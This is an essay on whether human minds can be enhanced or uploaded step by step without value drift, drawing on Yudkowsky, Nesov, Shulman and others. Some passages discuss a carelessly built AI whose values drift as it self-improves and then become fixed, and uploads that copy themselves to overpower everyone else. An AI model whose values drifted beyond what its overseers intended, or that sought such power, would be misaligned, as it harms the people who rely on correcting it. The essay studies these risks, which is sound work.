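# Whether a mind can be upgraded step by step without losing its values

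## What it means to upgrade a mind and keep its values

For decades, writers on artificial intelligence, joined more recently by some advocates of biotechnology, have argued over whether a human mind could become much more intelligent in stages and still care about the same things. An imaginary case illustrates most of the difficulty. A clinic offers a woman ten successive changes to her brain, each of which makes her noticeably better at solving problems. She loves her two children, hates lying, and gives money every month to a charity that treats blindness. Before she signs, she asks whether the person she is after the tenth change will still care about any of this.

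The clinic lets her stop at any point, but this protects her less than it seems to, because she makes only the first decision with an unaltered brain. By the tenth, her brain has been altered nine times. If the fourth change slightly weakened her feeling for her children, she will mind that loss slightly less when she decides whether to accept the fifth.

An upgrade here means any change to a mind that improves its ability to solve problems, whether by making it faster or larger, adding new connections or redesigning it.

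### Working on a brain and copying one

The clinic might work on her living brain. Biological enhancement means raising the intelligence of a living or future person through genes, drugs, implants or added tissue. Or it might copy her brain into a computer first and make its changes there. Whole brain emulation, the name for such a copy, is a computer simulation of one particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. A person who exists in this form is an upload. (No one has yet emulated a human brain.)

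Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, divide emulating a brain into scanning, modelling and running. Technicians preserve the brain, cut it up and image every piece. Most participants at the 2007 Oxford workshop behind the study thought the images would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software then traces the cells, maps their connections and estimates how strongly each cell acts on its neighbours. This produces a huge database and rules for how each part changes over time. Finally, a computer runs the model with a simulated body and surroundings.

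The most important point for the dispute is that emulating a brain requires little understanding of it. Sandberg and Bostrom think emulation mostly requires knowing how a piece of cortex is organised, not why it is organised that way. If the brain binds concepts together through rhythmic activity, for example, a correct simulation of the neurons will produce the rhythms, and the concepts, even if no one knows what the rhythms are for. They add that some understanding is still necessary to tell which data matter. They count a copy of an individual as successful if its activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's and it keeps most of the person's memories and skills. They don't list values separately, but presumably a good enough copy would keep those too.

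Someone can copy a brain circuit without knowing what it does, but to replace it with a better one, they have to find out or risk getting it wrong.

### From faster thinking to rewritten circuits

Upgrades differ in how far they reach into the workings of thought. The shallowest runs the same mind faster, which is really only open to an upload. Every step of the woman's thinking happens in the same order, with the same weight on the same considerations, and takes less time. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called a mind of this kind "weakly superhuman" and thought that strong superhumanity would be a profoundly different thing. He asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and whether a thousand years of being a dog would add up to any human insight. (If somebody had cleverly rewired the dog first, he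 allowed, one might see something different.)

A pure speed-up need not change how a mind makes decisions, so on its own it poses little threat to the mind's values. But a faster mind lives through more in the same amount of outside time, so any effect a very long life has on its values would come sooner. At a millionfold speed-up, one day of outside time holds about 2,700 years of experience. Vinge thought that after a few thousand years, a mind of fixed capacity would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person.

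Copying also leaves each mind as it was, at least at the moment of copying. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, pointed out that emulations, being software, would be cheap to copy and that the copies would then diverge. His concern is with the group. Evolutionary pressure could favour "superorganisms", sets of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the whole, and these might override human values although nobody had edited a single brain. (They might also solve global coordination problems, so he doesn't treat them as purely bad news.)

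Adding memory or brain tissue is a more internal kind of upgrade. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, 2024) describes growing more than a hundred million neurons in the laboratory and putting them into a living brain. Nobody knows how well they would connect with the existing neurons. If they did connect, the woman's old circuits would remain, but as part of a larger system.

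An engineer might next add connections between distant brain regions, using electrodes that both read from neurons and write to them. Long-range wiring takes up about half of the human brain but roughly a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests to Benson-Tilsen that fast communication between distant regions matters a lot for thinking. Present implants offer fewer than ten thousand connections, while a large effect would probably take over a million, and electrodes currently kill more neurons than they record. Added wiring could affect values because it changes which signals reach which parts of the brain, and how strongly. The woman might still have every feeling she had before, but some of them might carry less weight in her decisions.

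Changing genes before birth alters everything at once, in a sense, because the whole brain grows from a different starting point. Benson-Tilsen favours making a baby from a cell whose genome holds many of the variants associated with high IQ. He estimates that one technique, if biologists can develop it, could add about 50 IQ points. Editing the same variants into an adult's brain cells would do less, since learning windows have closed by then and many of the genes are no longer active. But the embryo case fits the woman's question badly because, unlike her, an embryo has no values to lose. One can only ask whether the child will grow up with values somewhere in the ordinary human range.

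The deepest change is to replace the circuits a mind uses to weigh its options with better ones. Emulation makes these circuits easy to access. An engineer working on an upload could read every internal state, rerun a thought exactly and try out two versions of a component side by side. But the engineer could do all this without knowing what would count as an improvement. Benson-Tilsen sorts methods by whether they copy nature's work or require people to figure things out for themselves. Improving an emulation is the second kind, while the gene route copies variants that already function in living people.

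This ordering is rough, and danger doesn't follow it exactly. Genes affect every part of the brain, yet Benson-Tilsen puts the risk to values much higher for emulation than for anything else he considers, partly because its builders would fill the gaps in their knowledge by trial and error. Still, the ordering shows where people disagree. Hardly anyone thinks that running faster would by itself make the woman stop loving her children. People disagree about new tissue, new wiring and new genes, and most of all about rewritten circuits.

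### What counts as a value

To tell whether her values survived, we have to separate them from everything else about her that ten changes would alter. Values are what a mind ultimately cares about and would act on after reflection. Suppose that after the third change she cancels her monthly donation. Perhaps she can now read the clinical trials and has learned that a different charity saves more people's sight for the same money. In that case, her beliefs have changed but she still has the same value. Or she may have stopped caring whether strangers go blind, which would mean she has lost the value. Someone who saw only the cancelled donation couldn't tell which had happened.

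Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, illustrated the difference between beliefs and values with a thought experiment. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes an imaginary planet whose politics revolve around which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters want the right and the Sinisters want the left. Both want fewer accidents, but they disagree about which side produces fewer, which can be tested. An outsider can see that they disagree about a fact, but the inhabitants would call it a moral issue and pick sides partly by their faction's traditional allegiance. Real people mix beliefs and values in much the same way, which makes it hard to check whether a mind's values have changed by asking for its opinions.

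Skills and moods are easier to set aside, because an upgrade is supposed to change skills, and moods pass. Personality is harder to set aside. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen (2026) loosely defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems that are bottlenecked on cognition (rather than, say, money or physical stamina). He excludes kindness, agreeableness, emotional regulation, determination and conscientiousness, but includes wisdom, good judgement and empathy, so his definition doesn't seem to fully separate being clever from being good. A method that strengthened the woman's empathy without changing her kindness would have to be very precise, and it isn't obvious that the brain keeps the two separate. Benson-Tilsen (2026) grants that a particular method of enhancement might affect people's interests or values, either directly or by favouring some kinds of thinking over others.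 He also grants that people can only raise what they can measure, which in practice means IQ, and that this could be distorting.

The change the woman fears is called value drift. Some writers apply the term whenever a mind's values have become altered or alien. It is more useful to define it narrowly, as a change in a mind's values that the mind, before the change, would reject on reflection.

This makes the earlier mind the judge. If the woman comes out of the tenth change indifferent to her children and perfectly content about it, her contentment counts for nothing, because the person who walked into the clinic would have been horrified. The words "on reflection" matter too. A smoker who loses the craving for cigarettes has lost a want, and most smokers would be glad of it. Nor has the woman drifted if she comes to care about the suffering of animals, provided that her earlier self, thinking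 it through, would have welcomed the change. (Writers who judge instead by a person's extrapolated volition, meaning what she would want if she knew more, thought faster and had reflected longer, can draw the line elsewhere.)

The definition is hard to apply because somebody has to work out what the earlier woman would conclude, on reflection, about a change she may not be able to picture. A theory of preference would be an account precise enough to determine what a given mind values and whether a given change leaves those values intact. Nobody has such a theory, and much of the dispute is about whether anybody needs one before starting to upgrade a mind.

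### Where the question came from

In an essay for a March 1993 symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre, Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He observed that people who talked about creating such intelligence usually had an AI project in mind. He contrasted this with what he called intelligence amplification, which starts with humans and extends their intelligence through networks, computer interfaces and eventually direct links to the brain. He used the term broadly enough that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation already counted as a modest example.

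Vinge thought amplification was very likely the easier road, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He had hoped it would also be clearly safer, but he ended up unsure. Humans carry millions of years of evolved rivalry, and he thought a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". He also raised the woman's question on a larger scale. A mind that lives indefinitely has to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have with the soul it started as, once it had become great enough and looked back.

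Later writers call the creature built from nothing a de novo AI, or new-built AI, meaning an artificial mind that is not a copy of any particular brain. In 2001 the Singularity Institute published a near-book-length work by Yudkowsky on how to make such a mind benevolent. By "Friendly AI" he meant AI systems that make real-world plans and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. The term later came to mean a superintelligent AI that reliably acts on human values. Yudkowsky did not assume that building a Friendly AI meant duplicating human friendship instincts, but he insisted that designers must not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. An AI may improve itself far past the human level, and a safeguard that depends on its weakness will then fail. A Friendly AI therefore has to keep its good conduct through far more than ten upgrades, so its designers face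 a version of the woman's problem too.

People who compared the two projects took four positions. Sceptics of upgrading hold that nobody can keep a mind's values fixed through deep changes without a theory of preference, and that anyone who had such a theory could use it to build a good mind from scratch. A reader commenting on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* put the objection briefly, writing that it isn't obvious how to scale up intelligence while maintaining preferences, and that this applies to enhanced humans too. Advocates of uploading answer that an uploaded person starts with human values, so the task is only to stay close to them, with the help of tests and backup copies. Advocates of moderate biological enhancement argue that somewhat smarter people would keep human brains and motives and would never have to become superintelligences. Others reject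 the assumption that a mind loses something when its values change, since people's values change as they grow up and learn, often for the better.

The people who raised the question wanted to know what to work on. They expected minds smarter than any human, and they believed that human survival depended on what those minds would want; Yudkowsky described the stakes as the future of humanity. They were interested in upgrading people mainly as a safe route to such minds, hoping that better minds would be in charge when machine superintelligence came. *SRG 4*, a post for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, recaps the book's paths to superintelligence, including emulation, cognitive enhancement and brain-computer interfaces, and notes that most of them probably lead to machine superintelligence eventually.

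Benson-Tilsen believes that the people now alive cannot work out in time how to build a powerful AI that leads to a humane world. He aims to produce many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. Yudkowsky now favours something similar. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the companion site to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends research into making people one or two steps smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann. Such people might solve the problem of giving an AI the right aims if they had years or decades and if the AI companies had stopped first. Both proposals assume that the smarter people would still want what the rest of humanity would hope they want. If ensuring this requires a finished theory of preference, spending years and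 money on brain scanners or embryo research won't remove the need for that theory, and somebody of ordinary intelligence will have to write it.

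## The case that upgrading a mind is no easier than building one

Most of the case that upgrading a mind requires such a theory comes from two short texts. Yudkowsky's essay "Growing Up is Hard", published in January 2009, argues from the way evolution built the brain. The other text is a comment from early 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. It argues that people can't hold their values constant while they change everything around them, because they don't know precisely what their values are. The two arguments are independent, so someone who thinks that brains tolerate change quite well could still accept the second.

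### Parts that evolved around one another

Testing makes a design robust over the range of conditions that came up in the tests, and sometimes a little beyond it. Yudkowsky therefore thought it was a mistake to conclude that human brains must be extremely robust because evolution has tested them and their ancestors' brains billions of times. Neurons have always died, so the brain copes with the death of a neuron. But evolution tested each part of the brain only alongside the other parts as they were at the time. Suppose that one region responds to faces and a second decides how much attention a face deserves. The second region's sensitivity suits the strength of signal that the first normally sends. If an upgrade enlarges the first region, its signal will grow, but the second region will still be tuned to the old, weaker signal.

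He then asked what would happen to somebody who made a series of such changes. The first may well work. Each later change has to work in a brain that the earlier ones have altered, and all the changes have to be compatible with each other. The fifth is more likely to break something than the first was, because the brain is now further from anything evolution tested. By the sixth, the first five may have used up the brain's tolerance for change.

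The danger grows here partly because changes can interact. Ten changes make 45 pairs, so a clinic that tested each change on a separate group of volunteers could get ten good results without learning how any pair interacts. The brain's tolerance for change may also run out, so a run of successes wouldn't necessarily mean the next change is safe. Yudkowsky offered no measurements of either effect. He assumed that the brain is a tightly fitted system and described how such a system would behave.

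He concluded that growing into a greater mind is about as hard as designing a new intelligent species, then called it harder because the work has to start from an existing design. Natural selection doesn't favor traits for their future usefulness, so it didn't favor brains that would be easy to upgrade. An AI designer who was free to choose the design could give the system clean, separate parts and prove that each replacement part was correct. He thought an AI built this way could upgrade itself a billion times in succession.

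A commenter objected that no intelligent system can know how it will react to everything, and cited the halting problem, the proof that no single method can tell for every program whether it will ever stop. Yudkowsky answered that such theorems rule out a method that covers all possible programs, but don't prevent anyone from understanding a program chosen because it is understandable. The commenter accepted that engineers might prove things about one part, but asked how they would know that the whole system had improved once that part began interacting with the rest and with an unpredictable world.

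That question seems to weaken the claim that upgrading a mind is harder than building one. The essay compares an actual brain with an ideal AI, but developers today mostly train their systems instead of writing them part by part, and the results are nothing like the clean design the essay assumes. Starting from an existing brain is a handicap for an engineer who wants separate parts, but it is also an advantage for anyone who wants human values, since an AI built from scratch starts with none.

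Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI might be able to upgrade people, by changing one thing in a brain while adjusting the five things that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those. People working without such help would have to become clever enough to modify themselves competently before the accumulated damage made every further change fatal. They could test changes on copies and restore earlier backups, but some forms of madness might take a while to appear, and goals might shift too gradually for anyone to notice.

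He also granted that unaided upgrading could succeed by trial and error, whereas AI demands precise knowledge from the start. But he feared that failed upgrades could be worse than death, because an upgraded person who went mad might end up ruling everyone else. He said he was predicting all this from his understanding and hadn't observed any of it. Years later he came to support a modest form of biological enhancement.

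### What evolution was not trying to do

The essay also uses Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that if an enhancement has no drawbacks and a simple mutation could have produced it, one should ask why human brains don't have it already. Some drugs improve memory by raising the activity of acetylcholine, a chemical that neurons use to signal to each other. The brain could presumably have evolved to make more of it. Since it didn't, perhaps the extra memory has a hidden drawback.

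Commenters found gaps in this argument. Evolution favoured people who raised many children on scarce food, so it would have selected against an enhancement that burned more energy, even one with no other drawback. Food is now cheap in much of the world. Brain size was also limited because a baby's head had to fit through its mother's pelvis, but surgeons can now deliver babies by caesarean section. One commenter pointed out that evolution would have eliminated a gene variant that made people geniuses who wanted only one child, although a parent choosing for a child might not mind. These replies explain how intelligence could rise without harming health or other abilities, but they don't address what the cleverer person would want. In the last example, the variant also changes how many children the person wants.

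Another commenter answered the argument about fitted parts more directly. If the trouble comes from altering one part relative to the others, an engineer could keep the proportions the same. The commenter thought that speeding up every part equally should work, and that adding neurons everywhere in the same ratio would probably work too. Evolution could do neither freely, because neurons can run only so fast and a body can carry only so many, so the absence of such brains in nature is no evidence that they would fail.

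Somebody replied that even speeding up a brain is not simple. The brain has no central clock, and it learns which events go together partly from the time between them, so a much faster brain might make the wrong associations. An upload whose simulated surroundings sped up along with it would avoid this. Adding neurons is harder, because not everything can stay in proportion. A region with twice as many neurons has roughly four times as many possible connections between them, so each neuron must either make more connections than before or connect to a smaller share of its neighbours. It may be that neither change matters, but a defender of the proposal would have to show that.

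### Two examples of brains out of balance

Yudkowsky used Williams syndrome to illustrate what happens when the proportions change. People with the syndrome are born without a small piece of chromosome 7. They are intensely sociable, and as children they show little of the usual fear of strangers. They find arithmetic and simple shape puzzles very hard, but their speech can be fluent and detailed.

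Yudkowsky took his explanation from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. On this account, the back of the cortex is unusually small while the frontal lobes are close to normal size, which gives the frontal lobes more influence than usual over the rest of the brain. Their signals about speech and other people dominate, so the child practises talking and finds everyone fascinating. Yudkowsky stressed that a shift in relative size, with nothing added to the brain, was enough to change what the person was drawn to. Someone who looked at human evolution and decided to enlarge the frontal cortex further might produce the same shift.

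The example has not aged very well. The essay has children with the syndrome often speaking early, in complex sentences, but researchers now find that most of them start talking late. Their vocabulary tends to be better than their other abilities would predict, while their grammar is roughly in line with them. One of the essay's first commenters had already said something similar, noting that people with the syndrome make characteristic errors of grammar and pick up the words of a foreign language without its syntax. Another suggested that they talk well because talking is what they can practise, much as people born without arms become dexterous with their feet. (He conceded that practice would not explain a child's lack of fear.)

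Explaining Williams syndrome by relative size also looks too simple. Geneticists have traced the syndrome to the loss of about 25 to 28 genes and linked one of them, GTF2I, to sociability. Mice that lack this gene in certain forebrain neurons become unusually sociable. People with an extra copy of the same stretch of chromosome often have the opposite difficulty, social anxiety. Brain imaging shows that in people with Williams syndrome, the amygdala, a region involved in fear, responds weakly to threatening faces. None of these findings requires the frontal lobes to be too large for the rest of the brain.

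So the syndrome is poor evidence about what a bigger frontal cortex would do, but it may still be decent evidence that the same biological machinery affects both what people can do and what they want. Losing about one gene in 800 changes both a person's sense of space and their feelings about strangers, and nobody would have guessed this from the genes.

But the woman in the clinic can learn only so much from Williams syndrome. The missing genes affect the brain throughout its growth, and she is already an adult. Doctors also tend to find the deletions that cause trouble, so the known syndromes are a biased sample of what small genetic changes do. People with Williams syndrome like company and trust too easily, but their concerns are still well within the human range. And because they are born with the deletion, they have no earlier self who would object to its effects.

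Psychosis was the other example, as when a college student suddenly becomes convinced that everyone around him is part of a conspiracy. The causes researchers were considering in 2009 included slightly too much dopamine in one place or too little glutamate in another, an imbalance that years of brain scans had not identified because it was so small. Drugs, tumours and lack of sleep can also cause psychosis. Yudkowsky inferred that the brain works properly only within a very narrow range.

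A commenter who knew the biology disagreed, writing that living systems are generally robust and do not depend on holding every chemical at exactly the right concentration. Most people who lose a night's sleep do not become psychotic. He added that this supports Yudkowsky in one way, because a system that resists failure also resists deliberate change. The ten changes may drive the woman mad if her brain is fragile, but if it is robust in the commenter's sense, they may do very little and pose no particular danger to her values.

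Psychosis is an odd model for value drift. The student's most visible problem is with his beliefs. He may hate betrayal exactly as much as he did before, and be terrified because he now sees it everywhere. His friends also notice, and a clinic would presumably stop if its third change made patients psychotic. The woman should worry more about a change that leaves her sane, cheerful and better at mathematics, but slightly less attached to her children. The essay mentions this possibility in a single sentence, and its examples do little to show how likely it is. The closest thing to evidence in the discussion came from a reader who had taken an antidepressant. It improved his mood and energy but also made him pick pointless arguments, a change he thought he would have missed if he were less self-observant.

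### The dilemma of 2010

The second argument, which doesn't depend on how fragile brains are, is that uploads would need the same clean theory to turn themselves into Friendly AIs as designers would need to build one from scratch. It comes from a reply to a LessWrong post that urged people to pursue whole brain emulation as a hedge, in case nobody built a Friendly AI in time. Vladimir Nesov, who often wrote on the forum about how to define preference, probably wrote the reply. He argued that uploads wouldn't avoid the problem, because they are people, and people are already crazy enough to endanger their own species.

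Nesov used "preference" to mean a person's values taken as a complete standard, one that also settles how the person's likes and wants should change. This standard is fixed by definition, but nobody can write it down. People instead have rules of thumb about it, which work in familiar circumstances but fail in the unfamiliar ones an upgrade brings. He concluded that people cannot hold a thing constant if they do not understand it.

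This left uploads with two bad options. They could stay almost exactly as they were, which would keep their values safe but bring almost no improvement while everyone waited for the theory. Or they could upgrade without the theory and let their values drift. At some point they might become intelligent and sane enough to stop and protect the values they had, but by then those would no longer be human values, and the result would be a powerful mind that was not quite Friendly.

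The first option is less far-fetched than it may sound, because a copied brain doesn't come with instructions for making it cleverer. *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”*, a summary of a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, makes a related point about which routes to human-level AI would lead on to something greater. Direct programming and machine learning are extendible methods, meaning that people who had reached human level with them could probably go further by doing more of the same. Brain emulation might turn out not to be. (On Chalmers's argument it would soon lead to a method that was extendible, so the delay might not last.)

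Yudkowsky expected something like the second option from a carelessly built AI. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he described an AI whose builders have only shallow insight into how it works. It improves itself haphazardly, and some of the changes that make it more capable may also alter its values. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to guarantee that further improvements won't change its values, which are fixed from then on. An upgraded person who learned to preserve values perfectly would likewise preserve the drifted ones, since those are the values they would have by then.

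Others in the discussion asked why the uploads wouldn't notice and correct themselves. Nesov answered that a system is stable around some point if small movements away from it lead to corrections back towards it. Values lack this stability, he argued, because the woman who decides on the fifth change judges it by whatever values the fourth has left her. The next shift will be unrelated to the last and so won't cancel it. Nesov also held that preference contains a great deal of detail and that losing even a small part of it would be very bad, so he expected a long series of harmless-looking steps to lose nearly everything. He gave no figures for how quickly such losses would add up.

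Nesov's main opponent in the exchange objected that Nesov had shown upgrading could go wrong but had given no idea how likely this was. If a Friendly AI would take too long to build, a small amount of drift in values might be worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe in the meantime. The opponent also doubted that every change in what people say they want would count as drift, because nobody's stated preferences match what they would endorse after full reflection. Upgrading might change people's deep values, or it might let them finally express the same deep values properly. Both outcomes would look alike from outside, at least at first.

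The two options also leave out some middle ground. Nesov's drifting uploads eventually become clever enough to secure their values, so the outcome depends on how much cleverness that takes and how far their values drift before they reach it. If a modest improvement were enough, a group of uploads could make it, stop, and write the theory while they were still nearly human. Others on the forum later proposed much the same plan. Nesov gives no reason in the comment to rule it out, other than his conviction that the drift would come first.

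It is also unclear who could check the result of such plans. *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, which is about building AI rather than upgrading people, argues that humans can't simply ask an AI to discover the structure of human values, because they are currently too confused about that structure to verify the answer. They would have the same problem verifying a theory written by an upgraded mind whose values might have drifted. If the drift were small, though, there might be less need to check, because the upgraded mind would still want more or less the right thing.

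### The combined argument in numbered steps

Neither text sets out its reasoning in premises. Put together, they come to something like this:

1. Any upgrade large enough to matter changes parts of the mind on which its values depend.
2. Some changes of this kind cause value drift.
3. Without a theory of preference, nobody can tell which ones do.
4. So a mind that keeps upgrading itself without such a theory will end up with values that it would originally have rejected.
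5. Anyone who had the theory could use it to build a new mind with good values.
6. So keeping a mind's values through large upgrades is no easier than building a good mind from nothing.

"No easier" is used here as computer scientists use it when they compare problems. One problem is no easier than another if any solution to the first would also solve the second. Steps 1 to 4 are meant to show that safe upgrading requires a theory of preference, and step 5 is meant to show that this theory would also solve the problem of building a mind. If either part of the argument fails, upgrading may be easier than building.

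Premise 2 is hard to dispute. The rest need more care.

Premise 1 is false as it stands, because running an upload faster could matter a great deal without changing how it weighs anything. The 2010 comment allows for this, suggesting that faster uploads might be useful as theorists, but it also raises the concern that they would hasten the danger. Not counting a speed-up as a real upgrade would rescue the premise, but might make it true by definition.

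For deeper changes the premise is more plausible. An engineer can design an AI whose goals are separate from its memory and planning, then change the planning without changing the goals. Human preferences seem harder to separate from the rest of the mind. The woman's concern for the blind might involve her memory of a particular uncle, her ability to imagine a dark street, and whatever makes her wince when she imagines it. Improving her memory and imagination would affect all of these.

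But values can depend on something without changing whenever it changes. Her love for her children depends on her blood supply, but a healthier heart would not make her love them differently. Premise 1 therefore has to mean that upgrades change things to which her values are sensitive. How many such things there are is an empirical question about brains, and neither text has much evidence on it apart from Williams syndrome and psychosis.

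Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because the changes people make may be safe even if nobody can tell which changes are safe. To reach step 4, the argument also needs the claim that safe changes are rare, or that a long enough series of changes is bound to include a bad one that nobody will undo. Nesov's points about detail and instability supply this claim, and most of his pessimism comes from it. His opponent said he had given no numbers for it.

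### Whether preserving something requires understanding it

People can sometimes hold something constant without understanding it, most clearly by copying it. Premise 3 assumes that they can't, which is wrong as a general rule. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) considered a future in which people learn to model small units of the brain, and so can upload themselves, before anyone knows how to make an AI with human-level intelligence. They wouldn't need a theory of what the uploads value to copy those values.

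People can also hold something steady by measuring it. They kept ovens and baths at a constant temperature long before they had a correct theory of heat, and once they had thermometers they could do it quite accurately. They needed a reading that rose with the temperature. If someone could find such a reading for values, a mind might check it during each upgrade and undo any upgrade that changed it.

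Nesov's remark about rules of thumb is a strong reply to this. Mercury freezes at about 39 degrees below zero, so a mercury thermometer is useless below that, but a person who had only used it indoors would have no reason to suspect this. Any measure of values would likewise have to be developed on ordinary human minds, whether it used what people say they care about, how they treat their families, or activity in some part of the brain. A large upgrade might break the connection between the measure and the values. For example, an upgraded woman would understand what the clinic hoped to hear and could say it whatever her values were. To know how far to trust a measurement beyond the range in which people tested it, one needs a theory of why it works.

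A third way to preserve something is to leave it alone, which takes less knowledge than understanding it but does require knowing where it is. Nobody knows where a mind's values are, and they may not be in any one place. Even if they were, leaving them alone might not be enough. Suppose the clinic found the circuits behind her concern for the blind and didn't touch them, but rebuilt the way she forms concepts. Those circuits used to respond to her old concept of a blind person. Her new concept may divide up the world quite differently, and whether the circuits respond to it depends on how the engineers connect the two. To connect them properly, the engineers have to know what the concern was about.

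Editing a mind, unlike copying one, seems to require understanding it. A copy is right if it matches the original, and a machine can check for a match without interpreting the contents. An upgrade is supposed to differ from the original, so someone has to work out which differences the person wanted and which she would have rejected. A list of the differences doesn't include that information.

*What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes a system that judges every proposed change to itself by its current values and allows only changes that would leave it with compatible ones. A person following this rule would refuse a pill that would make them a sociopath, because they don't currently want to be one. The rule is generally sensible, and it fits the definition of value drift because the earlier mind decides. But the example works because the pill's effect is known. The clinic's fourth treatment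 will not come with a warning that it makes patients care less about honesty. To apply the rule, the mind still needs to know what each change would do.

None of this shows that she needs a complete theory before the first change. She could learn something about small upgrades from a measurement reliable for small differences between fairly ordinary people. Premise 3 is much more convincing about a mind far outside human experience than about one slightly beyond it, and the texts by Yudkowsky and Nesov are mostly about the first kind. Yudkowsky was annoyed by people who wanted to be a hundred times as smart, and thought a jump of that size would amount to replacing the person with somebody else.

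### From checking a change to specifying a mind

If premises 1 to 4 are true, safe upgrading requires a theory of preference. Under premise 5, anyone with that theory could build a good new mind. Another participant in the 2010 discussion used this to argue that upgrading was pointless, because without a formal theory nobody could be confident that a given change was safe, and with one there would be better things to do than upgrade people.

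If a theory of preference can determine exactly what a given mind values, premise 5 is close to correct. Engineers could apply the theory to the woman's brain, or to many people's brains, and give the resulting statement of values to an AI as its goal. They would still have to build an AI capable enough to be useful and solve the separate, hard problem of making it pursue that goal. But people who wrote about this in 2009 and 2010 expected capable AI to arrive whether or not anyone solved the problem of its goals, so they saw the missing theory as the main obstacle.

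Upgrading seems to need less than this: a way to tell whether two minds have the same values, without having to state what those values are. A pair of scales can show that two sacks weigh the same even if nobody knows how much either weighs. If the clinic had an instrument like that for values, it could compare the woman before and after each change without finding out what she cares about.

One might answer that a perfect instrument for comparing values is enough for building a mind too, just as a miller who wants a second sack of the same weight can pour in grain until the scales balance. An AI designer with such an instrument could make one candidate after another and keep the first whose values matched. In practice this might take forever, because there are far more possible minds than a designer could try, but the designer could at least reject the bad ones. Premise 5 holds in this way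 only if the instrument works on any two minds, however different. It has to compare a woman with a machine that has no neurons, no childhood and possibly no feelings.

The clinic's instrument could be much more limited. The woman has nearly all the same circuits before and after the first change, and the engineers know exactly which ones they altered. A method for tracing the effects of a known change through an otherwise familiar brain might work without being useful for understanding an AI. Premise 5 assumes that the same theory would let us check a small change and specify a whole mind, but these might turn out to be separate achievements. The premise fails for a method like this, so the argument that upgrading is no easier than building fails too.

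A related distinction in *Deconfusing Human Values* points partly the other way. The research agenda suggests that building an AI with good aims probably takes a mathematically precise understanding of the structure of human values, but not necessarily of their content. Structure is roughly how values relate to one another and to decisions, while content is what people happen to care about. A designer who knew the structure would still have to get the content from somewhere, whereas the woman already has hers. If this is right, the upgrader and the designer may both need the hard mathematical understanding of structure, and the upgrader saves only the work of supplying the content.

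The advantage of a limited instrument also shrinks as the upgrades continue. By the tenth change, the clinic is comparing a mind that has had nine alterations with one that has had ten. The two are still much alike, but neither is like anyone the engineers have studied. If the instrument relied on knowledge of ordinary human brains, it may now be as unreliable as the thermometer in the cold. To keep using it, the engineers would have to understand a mind that no longer works like a person's, and the knowledge this requires looks increasingly like what an AI designer needs. This is probably the best argument that upgrading is no easier, but it applies to minds that have already changed a great deal. It gives much less reason to think that someone who wanted to change a mind only a little would need the whole theory first.

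At the time, hardly anybody was working on preference theory, the formal understanding of human goals under reflection. In a remark collected in *All of andreas's Comments + Replies*, a LessWrong commenter said that nobody was, while many people worked on AI and computational psychology. He meant it as advice about where one more researcher would make the most difference. This neglect also helps explain why some readers who accepted much of the argument still hoped that brain emulation would come first.

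## The case for uploading people first

In 2010, Nesov answered a LessWrong post that started from the fear that nobody would finish a Friendly AI in time. The world already has many fairly stable, fairly sane minds, and copying some of them into computers seemed easier to the author than designing a good mind from scratch. The uploaded scientists, thinking faster, could then design better computers and speed themselves up again.

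The author asked readers to compare two worlds. In one, scientists build an AI that they believe is friendly, examine it as well as they can and connect it to the internet. In the other, people upload a thousand of their best engineers, physicists, psychologists and philosophers, along with some business people because the project needs funding. The AI's designers may never get to correct a mistake, but if a few of the uploads turn out to be sociopaths, hundreds of others who are just as fast can stop them. The author also expected uploads to improve more slowly than a purpose-built AI, which would give people longer to intervene.

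Several commenters had a lower opinion of people. One wrote that no human being is stable or sane in the way a Friendly AI would be. Another pointed out that power corrupts, and that evolution has long rewarded those who are good at getting it. The argument about the thousand also assumes they stay roughly equal. Uploads are software, so an ambitious one could make ten thousand copies of himself, and one commenter thought ten thousand fast uploads might soon be able to win a war against everyone else. Someone else answered that uploading is safe for humanity as long as no person or small group can ever run much faster than everyone else, including other uploads. Choosing good people to scan wouldn't guarantee this, so somebody would have to control who gets the computers.

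### Why a working copy might also be a decent one

Carl Shulman seems to have written the most careful defence of uploading in the thread. He reported that researchers at the Singularity Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute agreed that it would probably be better if emulation arrived before AI built from scratch. He warned that further analysis might overturn this conclusion.

Shulman's main reason was that a team building an emulation would be less tempted to cut corners than a team building an AI. A team in a hurry can put too little work into an AI's goals and still end up with something capable and profitable. If an emulation's model of the neurons is badly wrong, though, the upload presumably can't hold a conversation, let alone do a job. An upload that can do both should be fairly close to the person whose brain the team scanned, motives included. Shulman acknowledged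 that a slightly damaged emulation might still be useful, which would leave some temptation, but he thought it would be weaker than with AI.

He also argued that emulations would be more familiar to us than other artificial minds. They make up a tiny part of the range of possible artificial minds, and people have thousands of years of experience with minds of that kind. Anyone supervising uploads could draw on what psychologists and employers know about how humans react to money, isolation and authority. Some AI built from scratch might be safer than any upload, but in 2010 nobody could say what sort of AI would come first.

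Shulman added that the brain's "spaghetti code" might slow runaway self-improvement. Programmers use the term for a program so tangled that a change in one place breaks something elsewhere. Yudkowsky had used the same tangle to argue that upgrades would go wrong. Both can be right, because an upload whose upgrades tend to go wrong would have trouble becoming superintelligent, which would suit people who want uploads to stay near the human level for a while.

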